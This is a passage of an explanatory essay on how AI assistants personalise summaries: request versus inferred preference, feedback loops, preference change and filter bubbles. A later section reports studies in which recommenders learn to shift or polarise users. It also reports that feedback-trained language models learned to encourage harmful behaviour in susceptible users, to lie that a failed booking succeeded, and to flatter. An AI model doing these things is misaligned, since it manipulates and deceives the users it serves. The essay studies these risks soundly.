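Suppose that Dana's assistant uses this rule with the weights from her reading history. It writes a summary mostly about ethical holdings, and she rates it 0.2 when her usual rating is 0.6. With a learning rate of 2, the weights change like this (the numbers are again invented):

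| Item | Old weight | Share of the summary | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical holdings | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Returns | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Fees | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Deadline | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

The weight for ethical holdings falls, but the order stays the same, with fees still third. Like a thumbs-down, a bad rating doesn't show what Dana wanted instead, so the rule spreads the lost weight proportionally over everything else. Her request for "fees, then returns" contains far more information than the rating. Ratings also provide no information when someone rates every summary equally badly, because each rating then matches that person's usual one.

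A system that always follows its current best guess can get stuck, since it mostly collects ratings on the aspects it already favours. Learning from clicks has a similar weakness. Roy and colleagues tested a version that always chose the highest-scoring sentences, and it adapted poorly when a simulated user's interests changed. A version that added some randomness to its choices recovered better. The drawback is that readers sometimes see content the system expects to matter less to them. That may be acceptable when the subject is washcloths, but less so when it is urgent email.

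The main accuracy test used ten simulated users, whose true weights the researchers knew but the system didn't. After 100 rounds of feedback, the system selected sentences for 50 new products. These sentences matched the true weights with an average score of 0.742, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that gave every aspect equal weight averaged 0.513.

This setting favoured the system because the simulated ratings depended on the same ten aspects that the system used. Real readers might care about something that isn't among the ten, or rate a summary badly because of its tone. Roy and colleagues also tried three evaluators that were more independent of the system. Learning from feedback raised the average rating by less than 0.005 with two of them and by about 0.022 with the third. One of the two gains was small because the system had started with nearly the right weights and had little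 left to learn.

Even if the method works equally well for real people, it may need more feedback than they will give. An inbox could provide enough emails for 100 ratings in a few months, but Dana gets only one pension report a year.

The researchers also tested the summaries on 61 volunteers. In each comparison, a volunteer was given a viewing scenario and two summaries of reviews of the same film or show, one tailored to the scenario and one generic. The volunteers found the tailored summary more useful in 69.9% of 259 comparisons and rated its relevance at 3.92 out of 5 on average, against 3.10 for the generic one. The scenario supplied the goal, so the study didn't test whether the system could learn what the volunteers themselves wanted. The result is good evidence that readers benefit when a summary follows a known goal, which supports asking people for their goals at least as much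 as it supports inferring them.

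## What should come first when the request and the inference disagree

Dana asked for fees first, then returns, while her reading history suggests an interest in ethical holdings. Whether she stated a preference or the assistant inferred it is a separate question from whether that preference is an impulse or something she would still want on reflection. Describing the case as a conflict between what she says and what she really wants confuses the two questions.

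Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, define revealed preferences as the choices people make among the options they notice, and considered preferences as the choices they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. A system can learn about either kind from what people state or from what it infers. Dana might type "fees, then returns" out of habit, or after thinking hard about what she needs. The assistant might infer her interest in ethical funds from one click on a lurid headline, or from a year of emails asking how to move her money out of arms makers.

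Clicks sometimes reflect little more than impulse. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave young adults one minute with a mock social media feed and counted how often they engaged with each post. Participants then divided ten coins among similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more. The study can't show how common this gap is, because it had only 20 participants and left out people who showed no gap.

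People can also be careless when they state what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a language model interviewed people about the feed they wanted and raised details they hadn't considered. 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the alternative and 23% were neutral. The preference was strongest among people who had at first left out their more specific or unusual wishes. The interview helped people state their wishes better, so the result doesn't support ignoring what they say.

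On average, people probably think more carefully about what they ask for than about what they click. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) note in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that stating a preference involves conscious reflection, while inference treats the person as passive. But this tendency doesn't settle what to do in a particular case.

### Why more reading can mean less benefit

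A system that learns from behaviour can serve people badly even if its designers only want to make them happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest finishes it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may wish the host had moved the bowl out of reach. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad instead, they would probably welcome a refill.

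Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user carries on automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

The reflective self gets an average value v from each item for as long as it remains interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, which is what the user could have gained by doing something else. On average, interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, which cost time and bring no benefit. This gives:

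expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self stays away and both figures are zero. The table shows examples with v = 2 and W = 1 (the numbers are invented).

| Content | p | q | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 6 |
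| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the sessions last six items, but one user gains 6 and the other gains 4. A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two sessions apart. If it keeps choosing whatever lengthens the session, it may make users steadily worse off until they suddenly quit.

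Moreish content may also be more valuable, so it isn't always bad. In another of the paper's examples, v rises along with p, and the benefit grows at first, then falls. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which someone who enjoys an idle half hour might dispute. And because it is a theory, it shows what can happen but not how often. Still, Dana's reading history has the same ambiguity.

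### Inferring what people ideally want

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to train a system on what people say they would ideally like to read. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023), 898 people looked at 52 social media posts about news articles and rated how likely they were to read each article now or save it for later. They also rated, out of 100, how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to.

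The researchers used these answers to train two sets of models, one to predict actual preferences and one to predict ideal ones. In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated 42 of the posts, giving only the "read now" and "save for later" ratings. The system then recommended each person one of ten other articles, chosen by their predicted actual preferences, by their predicted ideal preferences, or at random. Everyone had to read the recommended article, including those who would have chosen not to.

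Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions pointed to different articles.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
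| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People clicked less on the articles they would ideally want to read, and enjoyed them less, but felt better off for having read them. This last effect didn't depend on whether they had chosen the article themselves.

The comparison may be biased toward the ideal recommendations. When Khambatta and colleagues checked their models on the first group, the "ideal" article beat the "actual" one by about 15 points on ideal preferences, but the "actual" article won by only about 4 points on actual preferences. A system better at identifying what people actually wanted might have widened the gap in clicks and enjoyment. The benefits are also self-reported, and each person received only one recommendation.

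The experiment shows that a system can infer considered preferences well enough to be useful. But it compared two inferences, and nobody asked for a particular article, so it doesn't show that an inference should override a request. The system also relied on other people's stated ideals and on users' deliberate ratings, which is much more information than an assistant has from Dana's clicks alone.

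The closest later test is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), a study of 806 Twitter users. It compared tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Overall, users said they wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political choices less (by 0.18).

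Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about 20 tweets for each person by how much that person had said they wanted to see similar ones. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. People may endorse a one-sided selection even on reflection, so a selection that matches their considered preferences may still have other faults. The researchers recommend giving more weight to stated preferences while still using engagement.

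### A research tool that proposes changes

The most direct evidence on requests and inferences comes from MyScholarQA, a tool that answers researchers' questions with long reports based on scientific papers. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) designed the tool and describe it in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*. Users choose papers that reflect their interests, and a language model infers a profile of what they know, how they work and write, whom they write for and what positions they hold. Users can edit or switch off each inference.

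When a user asks a question, the tool proposes changes to the report, such as adding a section on metrics. It bases some proposals on the profile and others only on the question. The user approves, edits or rejects them, and the tool then writes the report and highlights the passages based on each approved proposal.

The researchers first tested the tool on simulated users, which they created by pairing questions with sets of papers by real authors. A language model judged whether each proposal contradicted the question. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the proposals, 93.2% of the generic ones were judged free of contradictions, compared with 84.0% of the personalised ones. The three other models showed the same pattern, with gaps of about 9 to 17 percentage points. Conflicts were more common when a user's papers had little to do with the question.

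The same judge also chose which set of proposals better suited each user's profile, and picked the personalised set more than 90% of the time. A developer who measured only this would have counted personalisation as a clear success and missed that the personalised proposals fit the question less well.

The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists who brought their own papers and questions. They made 1,044 judgements of profiles, proposals and parts of reports, and were satisfied 73% of the time. Of their complaints about proposals, 43.8% were that the proposal was too narrow and 23.6% that it strayed from the question.

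The complaint about narrowness matters because a proposal can be too narrow without contradicting the request. Suppose Dana asks about fees, and the assistant, knowing her interest in ethical investing, covers only the ethical funds' fees. It has stayed on the subject but answered a smaller question than she asked. A system that checks only for contradictions would miss this.

Language models couldn't reliably predict such complaints. Balepur and colleagues gave four models the material users had seen, along with examples, and asked them to predict whether the user would be satisfied. The test set contained two satisfactory outputs for every unsatisfactory one, and no model did significantly better than the 67% accuracy that would come from always predicting satisfaction. Training a model on more feedback from real users might help, but a system can't rely on a second model to detect when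 its inference is unwelcome.

Users generally liked approving proposals. One said the proposals let them "do what I cannot express in a perfect way". But some relied too much on the highlights. When the tool mistakenly highlighted nothing for an approved proposal, they assumed the content didn't exist. Dana could make a similar mistake if her assistant marked the passages about ethical holdings but missed one.

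In an earlier study, five participants liked generic and personalised proposals about equally, but all five preferred personalised reports to generic ones. This result is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to settle much. Neither study compared reports based on approved inferences with reports based on unapproved ones, so the value of the approval step is still uncertain.

### The case for following the request

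The argument for giving priority to the request has four premises:

1. A summary should serve the reader's purposes.
2. The reader usually knows what she wants from a document better than a system that has seen only traces of her behaviour.
3. She made the request for this document, while the inference comes from other settings.
4. She can check the summary against her request, but not against an inference she doesn't know about.

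Therefore, when the two conflict, the system should follow the request.

There is some evidence that readers know what they want. In Chopra and colleagues' news app, for example, people tended to choose versions that addressed their earlier complaints. The best objection is that a reader who hasn't seen the document can't ask for everything she would want from it, such as the deadline in Dana's case.

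The objection shows that Dana's request is incomplete, which justifies adding something to the summary. It doesn't justify moving fees below ethical holdings, since she knew about both subjects and said which mattered more. The case is harder if she carelessly typed "fees" out of habit. Following her request may then serve her badly, but the assistant would need some way of knowing she had been careless.

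### The case for following the inference

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. What matters is what the reader would want on reflection, whatever she typed.
2. Requests sometimes fail to express this, because people are hurried, forgetful or badly informed.
3. A system can sometimes infer it more accurately than the request expresses it.
4. The system can recognise when this is so.

Therefore, the system should sometimes follow the inference instead of the request.

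The experiment by Khambatta and colleagues gives some support to the idea that systems can infer considered preferences. The best objection is that a system can't easily tell when its inference is better than the request. High overall accuracy isn't enough, because the inference could still often be wrong when the two disagree.

Suppose only two subjects could come first in a summary. The request is right about which should come first 90% of the time, the inference is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 summaries, both will be right 72 times, only the request 18 times, only the inference 8 times, and neither twice. They disagree in 26 cases, and the inference is right in 8 of those, or 31%, even though it is right 80% of the time overall.

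Under these assumptions, the inference is the better guide in a disagreement only if it is more accurate than the request overall. Neither Khambatta and colleagues nor Balepur and colleagues measured this. A system may also have unusually good evidence in a particular case. If Dana wrote yesterday that her employer would now pay all her pension fees, the assistant could reasonably doubt an old instruction to put fees first. But this inference is strong because it rests on something she said recently, so it is little evidence that behaviour is a better guide than statements.

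### Three rules for a conflict

Always following the request over the inference is the simplest rule, and it is predictable and easy to check. However, a request such as "fees, then returns" doesn't specify how much space to give each item or what to do with the rest of the report.

Even when a system is supposed to follow this rule, a stored preference can affect the order. In *Beyond Preference Following*, Ji, Sun and Lu (2026) gave three models 64 rewriting tasks and stored preferences, some of which conflicted with the task. When a preference conflicted with a strict requirement, the models rarely followed the preference at the expense of the task. The rate was 0% for GPT-5.6-luna, 1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 9.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

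Goals that the user only suggested were more vulnerable to stored preferences than strict requirements were. In one task, the user asked for a notice about a room change and suggested opening with the new room and time, but the stored preference was to explain the reason first. Among responses that met all the strict requirements and followed the stored preference, preferences about order lowered quality the most, by an average of 0.66 on a five-point scale compared with the same model's response without a profile. The information was all there, but it came later than the user had asked. Dana may therefore get better results from "put fees first" than from "I care most about fees".

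A second rule is to blend the two sets of weights. If k is the share of trust that goes to the request, then for each item:

weight = k × stated weight + (1 − k) × inferred weight

In Dana's case, fees have a stated weight of 0.60 and an inferred weight of 0.15, while ethical holdings have a stated weight of 0.15 and an inferred weight of 0.60. Fees therefore get 0.15 + 0.45k and ethical holdings get 0.60 − 0.45k, so both weigh 0.375 at k = 0.5. Returns stay at 0.20 and the deadline at 0.05 for any k.

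| Value of k | Order of the summary | Score if the stated weights are right | Score if the inferred weights are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | Ethical holdings, returns, fees, deadline | 0.455 | 0.770 |
| 0.11 to 0.50 | Ethical holdings, fees, returns, deadline | 0.575 | 0.755 |
| 0.50 to 0.89 | Fees, ethical holdings, returns, deadline | 0.755 | 0.575 |
| Above 0.89 | Fees, returns, ethical holdings, deadline | 0.770 | 0.455 |

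Blending has an advantage because putting ethical holdings second lowers the score by only 0.015 if Dana's request was right, and raises it by 0.12 if the inference was right. If k is the probability that the stated weights are right, ordering by the blended weights gives the highest expected score. With k = 0.69, the share of disagreements in the earlier example in which the request did better, the blend averages 0.700 and her requested order averages 0.673.

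But the score leaves out whether Dana can rely on the assistant to follow her instructions, which matters to her. She asked for returns second and got ethical holdings, and she didn't know whether the assistant had misunderstood her or the holdings were major news. Any k between 0.5 and 0.89 gives her request more weight than the inference, yet the summary still doesn't follow it. An average gain of 0.027 seems a poor reason to make her instructions less reliable, especially since the assistant would have to guess k.

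Models may also give stored preferences too much weight. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested whether models could tell when a preference should determine an answer, support it or play no part. For example, a taste for music with a strong rhythm should play no part when someone wants audio to fall asleep to. When the right choice was to ignore a preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time and GPT-5 12%.

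The newer models that Ji and colleagues tested did better, with no confirmed case of an irrelevant preference affecting the response. But the judge couldn't decide in about 9% of cases. The stored preferences also included limits on when they applied, which an inferred profile may not have.

The deadline ranks last in both sets of weights, so it ranks last in every blend of them, whatever the value of k. If Dana would have given it a weight of 0.50 had she known about it, as in the earlier example, the highest score any blend can reach is 0.446.

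A third rule is that the assistant follows the request and uses inference only for what the request leaves open. In Dana's case, fees come first and returns second, and the assistant can arrange the rest using what it has inferred. This is the best general rule of the three because Dana can rely on her instructions and the assistant still uses what it knows. But inference should add to what she asked for without narrowing it, since MyScholarQA's users often complained about narrow proposals. An instruction she saved a year ago should also carry less weight than one she gave today.

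The difficult part is deciding what a request leaves open. Feng and colleagues propose a useful test of considering how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted a stored preference to apply. If another wording would have been much more natural, the preference probably doesn't apply. Prompting models to reason this way raised the share of cases in which they handled every preference correctly from 1% to 24% on the researchers' own benchmark, and from 48% to 73% on a set of failures from a commercial assistant.

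The test gives different results for Dana's two remaining items. She knows about ethical investing and could easily have mentioned it, so her silence is some evidence that it isn't a priority today. She didn't know the deadline existed, so not mentioning it is no evidence that she considers it unimportant. The assistant therefore has good reason to put the deadline third, ahead of ethical holdings, if it recognises that most people would want to know about a guarantee they could lose. This raises the score from 0.446 to 0.530 under the weights she would have given had she known about the deadline. Putting the deadline first would raise the score further, but she asked for the summary to open with fees.

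## How emphasis can change the goals it is meant to serve

Even an assistant that follows Dana's request has to order whatever the request leaves open, and that order affects what she reads. The assistant then treats what she reads as evidence of what she wants, and uses it to order the next summary. This feedback loop can have three results.

The assistant's estimate of Dana's interests may drift while her interests stay the same. Her interests may themselves change, which researchers call preference change. Or her stated priorities may shift to match the summaries, so that she asks for whatever the assistant has been putting first. Better statistics can correct a drifting estimate, but they can't undo a change in her interests. And if her requests reflect the summaries, they no longer give the assistant an independent check on its estimate.

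### A drifting estimate

Suppose that Dana also gets a daily news summary with two items, one about housing and one about transport. She likes the two subjects equally, and clicks through to the full article for half of the items she reads. She always reads the top item but reads the second only 30% of the time. The assistant happens to put housing on top for ten days. (The numbers here and in the next example are invented.)

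| | Housing (top) | Transport (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected times read | 10 | 3 |
| Expected clicks | 5 | 1.5 |
| Share of all clicks | 77% | 23% |
| Clicks per reading | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An assistant that only counts clicks will infer that Dana much prefers housing, and will keep putting it first. She can't correct this by clicking on transport more often, because even if she clicked every time she read about it, she would make 3 clicks on transport and 5 on housing.

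Dividing the clicks on each item by the number of times she read it gives the two subjects equal rates. But the assistant usually has a record only of what it showed her, and it showed both items ten times, so dividing by that number leaves housing's share at 77%. It needs an estimate of how much position affects reading, which it could get by swapping the order on some days. If each subject had been on top for five days, the expected clicks would have been equal without any correction.

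Following Dana's request leaves the problem in the rest of a summary. In the model of her pension summary, she has a 0.3 chance of reading the third item closely and a 0.1 chance for the fourth. Even if she liked both equally, the third would get 75% of their combined clicks.

### A changing interest

Now suppose that each time Dana reads about a subject, her interest in it grows slightly, and her chance of clicking on it next time rises by 2 percentage points. Housing is again on top for ten days.

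| | Housing (top) | Transport (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected clicks in ten days | 5.90 | 1.58 |
| Clicks per reading | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Expected chance of a click afterwards | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Dividing by times read corrects for the effect of position on what Dana reads, but her reading also changes what she likes. The result therefore no longer recovers the equal interests she started with. It doesn't show her current interests either, because it averages over a period in which they were changing.

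If the assistant then put transport on top for ten days, her expected chance of clicking would reach 0.76 for both subjects, so her interests would be equal again but well above 0.50. Data from the first day would be almost free of the assistant's influence, but would include at most one click on each subject.

After the first ten days, Dana prefers housing, so putting it on top suits her current interests. But that doesn't show the original order was right, since the opposite order would have made transport her favourite.

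### Requests that echo the summaries

Asking Dana what she wants may not solve the problem, because summaries can also affect what people say. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* reports an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search pages about debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or no summary. The summaries shifted people's attitudes in the direction of their slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries stressing harms shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more at the top of the page than in the middle. For summaries stressing benefits, the difference was too small to be reliable.

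The experiment measured opinions about issues, not interest in a subject, so it is only indirect evidence that Dana might start asking for whatever her summaries emphasise. If she did, the assistant would probably treat her request as confirmation that its emphasis had been right.

This is a reason to keep Dana's old requests. "Fees, then returns" is better evidence of what she wanted before the assistant had much chance to influence her, though it may be poor evidence of what she wants a year later.

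### The argument that changing readers pays

The assistant in these examples does not aim to influence Dana. A more serious worry is that a system can predict people better by making them more predictable. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) attributes this worry to the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

The argument starts from a system that earns a reward over time, such as clicks or approval. Some people bring in more reward than others because their choices are easier to predict or their tastes are easier to satisfy. If the system can make its readers more like those people, and its training can detect that this increases reward, then training will tend to produce a system that changes its readers, even if nobody intends it.

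Not every assistant is trained with such a reward. A model that only receives a profile in its instructions, which *PRISM-X* describes as the typical arrangement, doesn't learn from what Dana clicks next month. But its maker may still want to keep her as a customer. Miranda Bogen, who works on AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy group, argues in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that language models are fairly interchangeable, so companies use personalisation to make it harder for customers to leave. A company that keeps whichever version of its assistant retains users longest is applying the same kind of reward, only more slowly.

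### Evidence that AI changes what people want

Experiments with real people suggest that AI can change their preferences, although the main experiments concern emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute chat. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

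Before the chats, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had chosen AI. Most of the gap therefore came from people who talked to a human and then moved away from AI. Even so, a short chat that people hadn't necessarily asked for changed what they said they wanted next.

The same researchers also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among those assigned to personal topics, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. It rose from 24.9% to 34.4% among those assigned to open-ended topics and hardly changed among those assigned to non-personal ones. Reading summaries is probably most like the non-personal conversations, so the result gives little reason to expect the same effect from a pension summary.

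Some of these changes may reflect new information. People who chatted with an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, so they may still have wanted support but changed their minds about where to get it. Dana might likewise start reading about ethical funds because she learned from a summary that their fees are lower than she thought, without any change in what she cares about.

People can want more of something without enjoying it more. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people, using models adjusted to encourage a relationship with the user to varying degrees. Over four weeks with relationship-seeking AI, how much people wanted to continue diverged from how much they enjoyed it, and the trials found no clear benefit to psychological or social health. A system that treats continued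 use as approval could therefore strengthen users' desire to keep using it without benefiting them.

### Whether training finds the opportunity

Researchers have mostly tested the rest of the argument in simulations, where they can know what users want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes gradually moved towards the content they expected to see. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

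The researchers compared a recommender that considered only the next step with one that learned by trial and error to maximise engagement over a longer period. They also trained a long-term version that earned extra reward for content that suited users' starting tastes, or the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with users' starting tastes |
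|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with extra reward | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but drove users far from their original tastes. The extra reward largely prevented this, but reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which influencing users would be rewarded. The simulation therefore shows that a recommender can learn to influence users in such a setting, but not how often real systems have the same opportunity.

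Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a more elaborate strategy. Their system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing between left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own. The system learned to identify a user's side first, then recommend mostly opposing articles, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half of the session, it recommended articles from the user's own side. It did this with left-wing and right-wing users but not with a centrist, whom it couldn't polarise.

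A much simpler rule earned about as much reward by recommending sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the polarising strategy anyway. But the result suggests that polarising users brought little extra reward, even in a setting where the researchers had made it easy.

Language models can learn to influence the people who rate them, at least when those people are simulated. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on simulated users' approval. Some users approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else normally.

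In another task, a booking tool failed and users reacted badly when told. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel at all. Talking someone out of a trip because the booking failed changes their goal to make it easier to satisfy. A summariser trained on approval could similarly play down a subject it handles badly.

The evidence from real people is milder. In *PRISM-X*, training on people's ratings made models more flattering and more likely to try to form a relationship, because people rated these traits highly in short conversations. This shows that approval can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model then changed what people wanted.

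### Influence without an incentive

Kasirzadeh and Evans separate incentives from side effects by imagining a recommender system trained in a world where its recommendations have no effect on people's later preferences. If it would learn to recommend something different there, the real system is exploiting its influence.

The assistant that counts Dana's clicks responds only to past clicks, so it isn't doing this and would put housing on top in either world. Her interest in housing still grows as much as it would if the assistant had planned it. Carroll's short-sighted recommender also shifted users' tastes, although much less than the long-term one did.

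Making a system more short-sighted helps only up to a point. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that shortening a system's outlook can remove the incentive for influence that takes a long time to be rewarded. But some influence is rewarded immediately and does harm later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and reduces trust afterwards, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

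### Teachers and newspapers change interests too

Good teachers change what their students care about, and a good newspaper can interest its readers in a country they had barely heard of. Few people would call this manipulation. For a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot, as the 2024 paper points out, changing the user may be the whole purpose. Ashton and Franklin give the example of someone who dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that changed this person's taste would be helping them, so Ashton and Franklin object to penalising every departure from the tastes people would have developed without it.

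This is a good reply to anyone who thinks summaries shouldn't change a reader's interests, but it doesn't justify every influence a summary has.

Students usually know that a course is meant to change them. Readers of a printed newspaper all get the same front page, so they can discuss it and compare it with other papers. Dana, however, asked for a summary of a report, and she can't see how it would have looked in another order. These differences are matters of degree, since a newspaper may also choose headlines to increase sales. Researchers have therefore discussed several ways to tell welcome influence from unwelcome influence.

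### What people want to want

A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Ashton and Franklin propose judging changes to a person's preferences by whether they fit that person's second-order preferences, which they call meta-preferences. They suggest that a system could warn people how a recommendation might change them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. One advantage of this approach is that second-order preferences tend to be more stable than first-order ones. For example, a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy.

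Often, however, users have no such preference. Dana has probably never considered whether she would like to care more about ethical investing. If she has, her view may be weak, and Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that a weak second-order preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. Asking for consent also requires predicting how an item will change her, which is much harder than predicting whether she will click on it.

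A system could even change the second-order preference first. If summaries convinced Dana that responsible people care about ethical investing, she might come to want to care about it too, and encouraging that interest could then be defended as helping her. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this problem and leave open how easy such a change would be.

Appealing to considered preferences doesn't avoid the difficulty. Franklin and colleagues argue that the usual conditions for a considered preference, such as calm reflection and full information, are themselves second-order preferences. Some people feel that emotional moments reveal what they truly want.

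### Whether people are glad afterwards

Another test is whether people approve of the change afterwards. Khambatta and colleagues used a simple version when they asked people whether they felt better off after reading a recommended article. That is reasonable for one article, which is unlikely to alter the standards people judge by, but a year of summaries might alter them.

The 2024 paper uses an imaginary man called Bob to illustrate the problem. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want more of them once he believed them. He values the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. If a system tries to maximise his total approval over three or more steps, its best strategy is to convert him. The converted Bob is satisfied, so if asked afterwards, he would approve of the influence he originally opposed.

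Relying on people's original preferences has the opposite fault. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep steering him towards them, even if he later began to change his mind. This approach can also make people miserable. Another imaginary character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life.

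Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a stricter standard for their 2024 examples. Under it, a system may influence someone only if every version of that person, before or after any change the system could cause, would find the result at least as good as having no system. This rules out converting Bob, but it can also rule out nearly everything else. In his case, the only strategy that passes is doing nothing. That isn't an option for a summary, because something must come first.

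### Whether people know about the influence

Franklin and colleagues describe the view that hidden influence is wrong because it keeps people from understanding why they want what they want. If Dana knew that ethical holdings were at the top because of her reading history, she could allow for that when deciding how much the news mattered.

But awareness doesn't always protect people. Ashton and Franklin side with philosophers who think that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and understand how. Participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments knew whether they were talking to an AI or a human, and the conversation still affected their next choice. But they may not have realised that it would, so this doesn't show that a specific warning would fail.

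Influence that people are unaware of isn't always wrong either. Someone may grow fond of jazz because a flatmate plays it every evening, and never work out where the taste came from, but the flatmate hasn't wronged them.

The tests can also conflict. If an assistant leads with ethical holdings for several years, Dana may come to care about them more than fees, be glad that she does, and never notice the assistant's part in it. Her approval counts in favour of the change and her lack of awareness counts against it, while her second-order preferences don't help because she had none on the subject. Whichever consideration is stronger, her new interest isn't evidence that the assistant was right to lead with ethical holdings, because she might have come to care just as sincerely about something else if the assistant had led with that.

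## Whether personalised summaries create filter bubbles

If Dana's assistant keeps leading with ethical holdings, she may hear less and less about the rest of her pension fund. A filter bubble forms when personalisation keeps a reader from information outside their assumed interests, usually without the reader noticing. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) credit the idea to Eli Pariser, whose 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* made the term popular.

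What people read and how they think are separate matters, and the term usually combines three claims:

1. Readers see different things from one another.
2. Each reader sees fewer kinds of things.
3. Readers' beliefs suffer, for example by becoming more extreme or less accurate.

Any of these can be true without the others. Dana and a colleague could get different summaries of the same report that each cover four subjects, so neither sees less variety. Every member of the fund could get the same summary about nothing but fees, which would be narrow without being personalised. Dana could read only about fees for a year without coming to believe anything false. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025) treats narrowing as part of the definition of a filter bubble, but polarisation only as a possible consequence.

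### How a summary differs from a feed

A feed selects which items Dana sees, while a summary also selects what she sees of each item. If she scrolls past an article in a feed, she has usually seen the headline and knows that she hasn't read the rest. If a summary of her pension report leaves out the deadline, nothing shows her that it is missing, and she will probably think she has dealt with the report.

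Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. Search engines and social media influence which information people see, while language models also rewrite it. Summarisers are meant to save people from reading the full article, so readers have little reason to look for mistakes and few means of finding them.

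Some assistants choose both which stories to show and which points to keep from each. Suppose a news assistant picks 10 of the day's 40 stories and keeps a third of the points in each. If every story has the same number of points, the reader gets a twelfth of the total. If the same profile guides both choices, a wrong guess about the reader's interests will affect both the selection of stories and their summaries.

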